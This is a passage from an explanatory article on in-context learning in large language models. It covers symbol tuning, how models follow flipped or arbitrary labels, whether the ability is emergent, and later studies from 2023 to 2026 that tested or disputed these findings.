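### Flipped labels with the scoring reversed

The May paper scores flipped labels the opposite way from the March paper. This time the team flipped the test labels as well as the exemplars' labels, so a high score means the model followed the flip. If every answer a model gives is one of the two permitted labels, its May score is 100 minus its March score.

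The team evaluated the models with flipped labels on the six test datasets that have two classes. Flan-PaLM-540B scored 20.7% before symbol tuning, so it mostly gave the ordinary label despite the flipped labels in the exemplars. Afterwards it scored 54.7%. The 8B model rose from 26.5% to 53.0%, the 62B model from 23.8% to 57.5%, and Flan-cont-PaLM-62B from 27.3% to 62.3%. More instruction tuning changed the scores by less than two points, so extra training can't explain these gains. The training data contained no flipped labels.

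A score near 50% is still a weak result, since guessing would produce the same score. Wei and colleagues concede that average performance is "not significantly better than random guessing". With about 400 test items, the standard error is 2.6 points, so the 8B and 540B models aren't clearly above chance, while Flan-cont-PaLM-62B is, at least on these six tasks. Symbol-tuned models followed the flipped labels much more often than chance on overruling, subjectivity and complaints, but the other tasks pulled the average down.

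On average the symbol-tuned models matched or beat the original PaLM models, so the method restored roughly what instruction tuning had removed. This also means PaLM itself did little or no better than chance here. But in March its accuracy of 31% was equivalent to 69% on the May scale. The datasets were different, and the March prompts had 16 exemplars per class instead of four, so the two papers don't give a single figure for how well PaLM follows flipped labels.

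### Which parts of the training matter

The team repeated the tuning with one feature changed at a time, mostly without the 540B model to save computation. The type of symbol made the biggest difference to flipped labels:

| Model | Before symbol tuning | Integers only | Letter strings only | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | 26.5 | 33.3 | 34.3 | 54.8 |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | 23.8 | 30.7 | 33.5 | 54.2 |
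| Flan-cont-PaLM-62B | 27.3 | 32.5 | 33.5 | 59.8 |

Integers and letter strings have little meaning, but the model must disregard the associations of a word such as "peter". Tuning on words would therefore better prepare the model for a prompt in which "positive" stands for "negative".

The same practice may hurt when the words have their usual meanings. With relevant labels and no instruction, the 8B model's score fell from 61.6 to 56.6 after tuning on words alone, but rose to 65.5 after tuning on integers alone. Tuning on integers also raised its score with unrelated labels by about ten points. Integers therefore gave the small model much of the benefit without the loss, but they did little for flipped labels. The 8B and 62B models scored best on list functions after tuning on words, so those gains didn't depend on having numbers as labels.

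Other changes to the training data had these effects:

- **Number of datasets.** More datasets generally helped, with signs of levelling off. Tuning on only one or two could improve results with unrelated labels while lowering them with relevant ones.
- **Number of symbols.** Cutting each type from 10,000 symbols to 1,000, 100 or 10 lowered accuracy only slightly, and most for the 8B model.
- **Share of symbol data.** When the team mixed in instruction-tuning data, 16% of symbol data was enough for most of the change in the four settings. Following flipped labels, however, kept improving as the share rose.
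- **Length of training.** Most of the change came within 1,000 to 2,000 steps. The 540B model got worse in all four settings after 1,000 steps, which is the point the team used for its main results. They measured this on the same eleven test tasks, so if they chose the stopping point from those scores, the 540B results are somewhat too favourable.

As a sanity check, the team also tuned models on prompts that gave every exemplar its own random symbol, so there was no rule to learn. On tasks with unrelated labels, these models did no better than models without symbol tuning, and sometimes worse. This shows that exposure to strange labels isn't enough, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of learning the input-label mapping. With 30,000 symbols to draw from, the right answer would almost never appear among the exemplars, so the model also couldn't learn to choose one of the prompt's own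 labels. Shuffling two fixed symbols among the exemplars would have removed the mapping while still letting the model learn to choose from the prompt's labels.

### Effects on other abilities

The team also checked whether symbol tuning damaged what the models could already do. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The three larger models' scores on both changed by only about one point. The 8B model fell from 49.5% to 47.5% on MMLU and from 36.2% to 33.0% on BIG-Bench Hard. The MMLU drop may be noise, since 1,000 more steps of instruction tuning had lowered that score to 47.2% and another 1,000 had raised it to 49.0%.

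Symbol tuning includes no zero-shot prompts because a model can't infer an arbitrary label without exemplars. On zero-shot MMLU, no model lost more than 1.7 points. The training also includes no chain-of-thought examples, but the larger models performed about as well with chain-of-thought prompting as they had before symbol tuning. The 540B model gained 1.5 points on BIG-Bench Hard.

After symbol tuning, the 8B model's chain-of-thought score on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 30.5% to 17.7%, and the team couldn't explain why. On one task, which asks whether a person in a chain of truth-tellers and liars is telling the truth, its accuracy dropped from 49.6% to 3.6%. A model that answered yes or no at random would get about half of these right, so the symbol-tuned model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

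## 2023 to 2026: how others tested, explained and disputed the findings

A reviewer surveying in-context learning for The Gradient in 2023 took the March results to mean that the question of whether models learn anything new from a prompt "is not yes or no", because larger models learn from exemplars and small ones don't seem to. Sewon Min, the first author of the random-label paper, defined learning more strictly in an interview for the same review. If it means gaining a new ability, Min said, then "learning has to be with gradient updates", which change the weights. By that definition, anything a model does with a prompt would come from its earlier training.

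The March results don't refute this view, since a model that follows flipped labels may have acquired a general ability during training to follow whatever pairing a prompt contains. Much of the disagreement is about what "learning" means. The empirical questions are which models use the pairing of inputs with labels, and how far they follow it when it contradicts their priors.

### Recognizing a task and learning one

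Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguished task recognition, which relies on semantic priors, from task learning, the ability to learn a new input-label mapping. They measured recognition with randomly assigned ordinary labels. For task learning, they replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removed all wording that described the task. They changed which number stood for which class from prompt to prompt, because they had found that models tend to associate even "0" with "negative".

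They averaged results over 16 datasets for GPT-3 and two families of models with published weights, LLaMA and OPT. Recognition stayed roughly flat as models grew or received more exemplars. Even the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model beat guessing by about ten points with eight exemplars. Task learning improved with both size and exemplars. With 16 exemplars, the 66-billion-parameter OPT model and davinci did as well with abstract labels as with ordinary ones.

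This supports the March finding on unrelated labels, using several models of known size. It also raises a problem for the March paper, which counted davinci as a "small" model partly because it handled unrelated labels badly. The two teams used different tasks, labels and prompts, any of which might explain the difference.

Task learning improved less on inference between sentences than on sentiment, which is easier. Pan and colleagues also conceded that task learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which a model links the patterns in the exemplars to concepts it already has. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked task recognition and task learning through training and found that the two compete, and that ICL tends to be worse when they compete more strongly. The team also combined two small models, which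 together outperformed a model with more than twice the parameters, so increasing size isn't the only way to improve ICL.

### Following flipped labels with less certainty

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) directly disputed the March claims in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on nine datasets. They measured both accuracy and the probability each model assigned to each label, for every number of exemplars that fit in the prompt.

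Random labels lowered the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the right answers on all nine datasets. Kossen and his co-authors think Min and colleagues saw little effect because they measured accuracy, which is less sensitive, used too few exemplars (16), and tested nearly all small models.

They also built a task that no model could have seen in training, using private messages between two of the paper's authors. Each model had to identify who wrote each message, and all except Falcon-7B-Instruct did better than guessing. This is stronger evidence of learning than the "foo" and "bar" tests, because the models had to learn from the exemplars how the two writers differ as well as which label belonged to whom.

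When the exemplars had flipped labels, the models gave answers matching those labels well above the rate expected from guessing. They were still less certain than with ordinary labels, and this difference levelled off as exemplars were added. The team measured uncertainty as entropy, which is zero for a certain answer and about 0.69, in natural units, for two equally likely ones. On film reviews, flipped labels raised entropy by 0.52 for LLaMA-2-7B and by 0.17 for LLaMA-2-70B. On news topics, however, the gap grew with model size, from 0.75 to 1.00. Telling the models in the prompt that the labels were flipped helped when there were few exemplars, but not when there were many.

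Kossen and colleagues concluded that their results support neither the claim that large models can override prior knowledge nor the claim that small models ignore flipped labels. Their objection about large models depends on a stricter meaning of "override", which requires the prior to stop mattering altogether, as it would for an ideal learner with enough data. In March, Wei, Zhou and their co-authors had asked whether the answers changed, and by that standard the large models in the later experiments did override their priors. The objection about small models is more damaging, since Kossen and colleagues saw the same pattern across models, including those with 7 billion parameters.

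They also switched between ordinary and flipped labels partway through a prompt. The models tended to follow whichever rule came later, even when the prompt contained equal numbers of exemplars for each.

### Whether the ability is emergent

Jason Wei, Zhou and their co-authors had warned in 2022 that a choice of score can make steady progress look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed this into a general argument. Suppose a model with $N$ parameters gets one token right with probability

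$$p(N)=\exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right),\qquad c>0,\ \alpha<0,$$

which rises smoothly with size. If an answer has five tokens and all must be right, the chance of success is roughly $p^5$. As $p$ goes from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, this chance goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, so a test that gives no partial credit shows a late, steep rise.

The three found that over 92% of the abilities listed as emergent on BIG-Bench appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. One requires an exact match, and the other counts only whether the right option received the highest probability. For LaMDA, a Google model family, the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

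The March tests used accuracy, which also depends only on the answer the model gives. Suppose three models of increasing size give the flipped label probabilities of 30%, 45% and 60% on every item. The probability rises evenly, but every answer switches between the second model and the third. The March scores therefore don't show that the ability appears suddenly, although the difference between the largest PaLM and the smaller ones remains. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities.

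Later work found jumps in performance that persist under a different score. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), performance on two exam-style tests, MMLU and C-Eval, rose sharply once the model's training loss fell below a certain level, even under the Brier score. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. The exam results don't settle whether it explains the flipped-label findings. Testing that would require probabilities from many models that differ only in size.

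### Adding hundreds of exemplars

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues tested much longer prompts than those of the March paper, including some with flipped sentiment labels on financial news. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, credits Agarwal's paper with showing that many exemplars can overcome a model's biases. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, cites it as evidence that smaller models struggle to override label meanings even with hundreds of exemplars. Both could be right if smaller models need more exemplars or stop improving sooner, but neither summary gives the number of exemplars needed to override the prior.

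*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reuses the financial-news test. The model needed substantially more exemplars to adopt flipped labels than to adopt a persona, as one would expect if exemplars act as evidence against a strong prior. If they do, the levelling-off that Kossen and colleagues observed might be partly due to how few exemplars fitted into their models' prompts, though they doubted that more exemplars would close the gap.

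### A theory of why size matters

Shi and colleagues proposed a mathematical explanation in 2024. Their simplest model is a one-layer transformer with linear attention, trained on regression prompts. Each input is a list of numbers. The inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ measure how much they vary in each direction. The model's size is its rank $r$, the number of independent directions it can use.

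They proved that the best model of rank $r$ keeps the $r$ directions with the most variation and drops the rest. The weights are

$$v_i=\frac{N}{(N+1)\lambda_i+\operatorname{tr}D}\quad\text{for } i\le r,\qquad v_i=0\quad\text{for } i>r.$$

Here $N$ is the number of exemplars in each training prompt, and $\operatorname{tr}D$ is the sum of the eigenvalues. Take eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 0.25, which add up to 5.25, and $N=20$:

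$$v_1=\frac{20}{84+5.25}\approx0.22,\qquad v_2=\frac{20}{21+5.25}\approx0.76,\qquad v_3=\frac{20}{5.25+5.25}\approx1.90.$$

A rank-1 model has only the weight 0.22, while a rank-3 model has all three weights. The weakest direction gets the largest weight to compensate for its small variation. Given many exemplars, the rank-3 model recovers 90%, 76% and 48% of the true coefficients in the three directions, a share of $\lambda_i v_i$ in each.

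Now suppose that the labels depend only on the first direction, with a coefficient of 1. The other two directions contain nothing useful, but the rank-3 model still picks up random fluctuations in them. With $M$ exemplars in the test prompt and random label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, its expected squared error exceeds that of the rank-1 model by

$$\frac{1}{M}\,(4+\sigma^2)\,(0.76^2+0.48^2).$$

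For $M=16$ this is about 0.20 without label noise and 0.40 with $\sigma^2=4$. Shi and colleagues derived a similar result for a two-layer parity classifier whose size is measured by its number of attention heads. In both settings, larger models use more features and so pick up more noise.

The difficulty is that flipping every label isn't random noise. If a prompt flips a share $q$ of labels coded as $+1$ and $-1$, the variance of the flips is $4q(1-q)$. It peaks when half the labels are flipped and falls to zero when all of them are. In the regression model, the prediction for a new input $x_{\text{new}}$ is

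$$\hat y=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}y_j\,x_j^{\top}U\,x_{\text{new}},$$

where the matrix $U$ contains the weights $v_i$. Reversing the sign of every label $y_j$ reverses the prediction at any rank, so a rank-1 model follows a complete flip just as faithfully as a rank-3 model. The parity model behaves differently, because its units come in matched pairs of opposite sign. A complete flip leaves its prediction unchanged, again at both sizes.

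Neither theoretical model has a semantic prior for the exemplars to override, so neither reproduces the difference between small and large language models when all labels are flipped. The theory may help explain why larger models lose more accuracy when some labels are wrong, but not why their accuracy falls far below chance when all labels are wrong.

The team's experiments with real models support the March paper better than the theory does. The team tested Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on five datasets, with 16 exemplars per prompt, 1,000 test prompts per dataset and five repetitions. As more labels were flipped, small models' accuracy stayed flat and seldom dropped below chance, while large models' accuracy fell. The effect appeared in both chat models and base models, which have had no instruction tuning, and was at least as strong in the base models. Kossen and colleagues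 found that flipped labels affected small models more than this, possibly because they put as many exemplars in the prompt as would fit.

### Small models in 2025 and 2026

Krishna Kumar tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks and concluded that prompts with a few examples can't override the meanings of labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which is impossible, so even a model that followed every flip would score zero.

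The share of answers that match the flipped labels is more informative. On film reviews from SST-2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched them 52.6% of the time after eight exemplars. The table gives this share for the two-class tasks. It is 100 minus the reported accuracy, because Krishna Kumar left out unrecognizable answers. Google's Gemma models in the table are all instruction-tuned.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B base | Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
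|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 62.6 | 52.6 | 33.1 | 18.4 | 37.0 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 58.9 | 51.6 | 40.8 | 18.9 | 42.6 |
| ETHOS (hate speech) | 65.4 | 46.3 | 64.1 | 42.7 | 56.9 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 39.9 | 28.4 | 44.7 | 25.3 | 37.3 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 45.6 | 55.3 | 50.5 | 40.7 | 27.8 |

The base Llama model followed the flip more than half the time on three of the five tasks, so an 8-billion-parameter model can at least partly override label meanings. On four tasks, it also followed the flip more often than its instruction-tuned version did, which fits the March comparison of PaLM with Flan-PaLM. Larger Gemma models don't consistently follow the flip more often than smaller ones.

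These prompts also made the prior harder to override than the March prompts did. They kept an ordinary instruction, such as to classify the sentiment of a review as "POS" or "NEG", so the exemplars contradicted the instruction as well as the prior. They contained at most eight exemplars, while the March prompts had 32 for a two-class task. The base model's accuracy on SST-2 fell from 83.4% with two exemplars to 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight, so more exemplars might have lowered it further.

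Other small models also respond to flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compares transformers with state-space models, which process text without attention, and with hybrids of the two. All of them, including models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, gained from exemplars with flipped labels on tasks that depend on the text in the prompt. Transformers gained the most. But a model can gain from exemplars without following the flip more often than chance.

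Liu studied how six base models, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, choose from the labels in a prompt. The main task was to decide whether a description matched a dog or a cat. When all eight exemplars had the label "cat", the models got at most 12% of the dog descriptions right, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. In another test, Liu labelled the exemplars with five nonsense words, including "foo" and "bar". Four models gave those words 42% to 67% of the total probability, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%.

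Small models can therefore easily stop using a familiar label. But these exemplars contained no rule linking descriptions to nonsense words, so the models had picked up a set of answers without learning a mapping. Liu also examined the internal states of Llama-3.2-1B when every exemplar had the label "cat". For dog descriptions, the middle layers almost always favoured "dog", so the model had the relevant knowledge, but the later layers replaced "dog" with "cat".

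Liu considers the nonsense-word result incompatible with the Bayesian theory of Xie and colleagues. Under that theory, the model should return to the ordinary labels, because the mixed nonsense words match no coherent concept. Liu's objection holds only if the model learned no concept in training such as "choose an answer from the words used so far". Neither Krishna Kumar nor Liu tested a model with more than 12 billion parameters, and Liu leaves open whether models with 70 billion or more would behave differently.

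### Later uses of symbol tuning

Krishna Kumar recommends symbol tuning, among other methods, for tasks where labels have unusual meanings. Other researchers have used it to test whether a system can learn a task from examples alone. *Investigating the Effectiveness of HyperTuning via Gisting* (2024) applied it to Llama-2 and to HyperLlama, which uses a second network to turn examples into adjustments to a Llama model. The study evaluated both on the eleven classification datasets from the May 2023 paper, without instructions and with replaced labels. Unlike Flan-PaLM, these models had no earlier instruction tuning.

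*Spoken Language Understanding on Unseen Tasks With In-Context Learning* (2025) applies symbol tuning to models that classify speech and compares it with random-label fine-tuning. Symbol tuning scored higher in one comparison (63.2 to 54.3), much lower in another (22.6 to 47.0), and slightly lower in three others, by 0.2 to 4.2 points.
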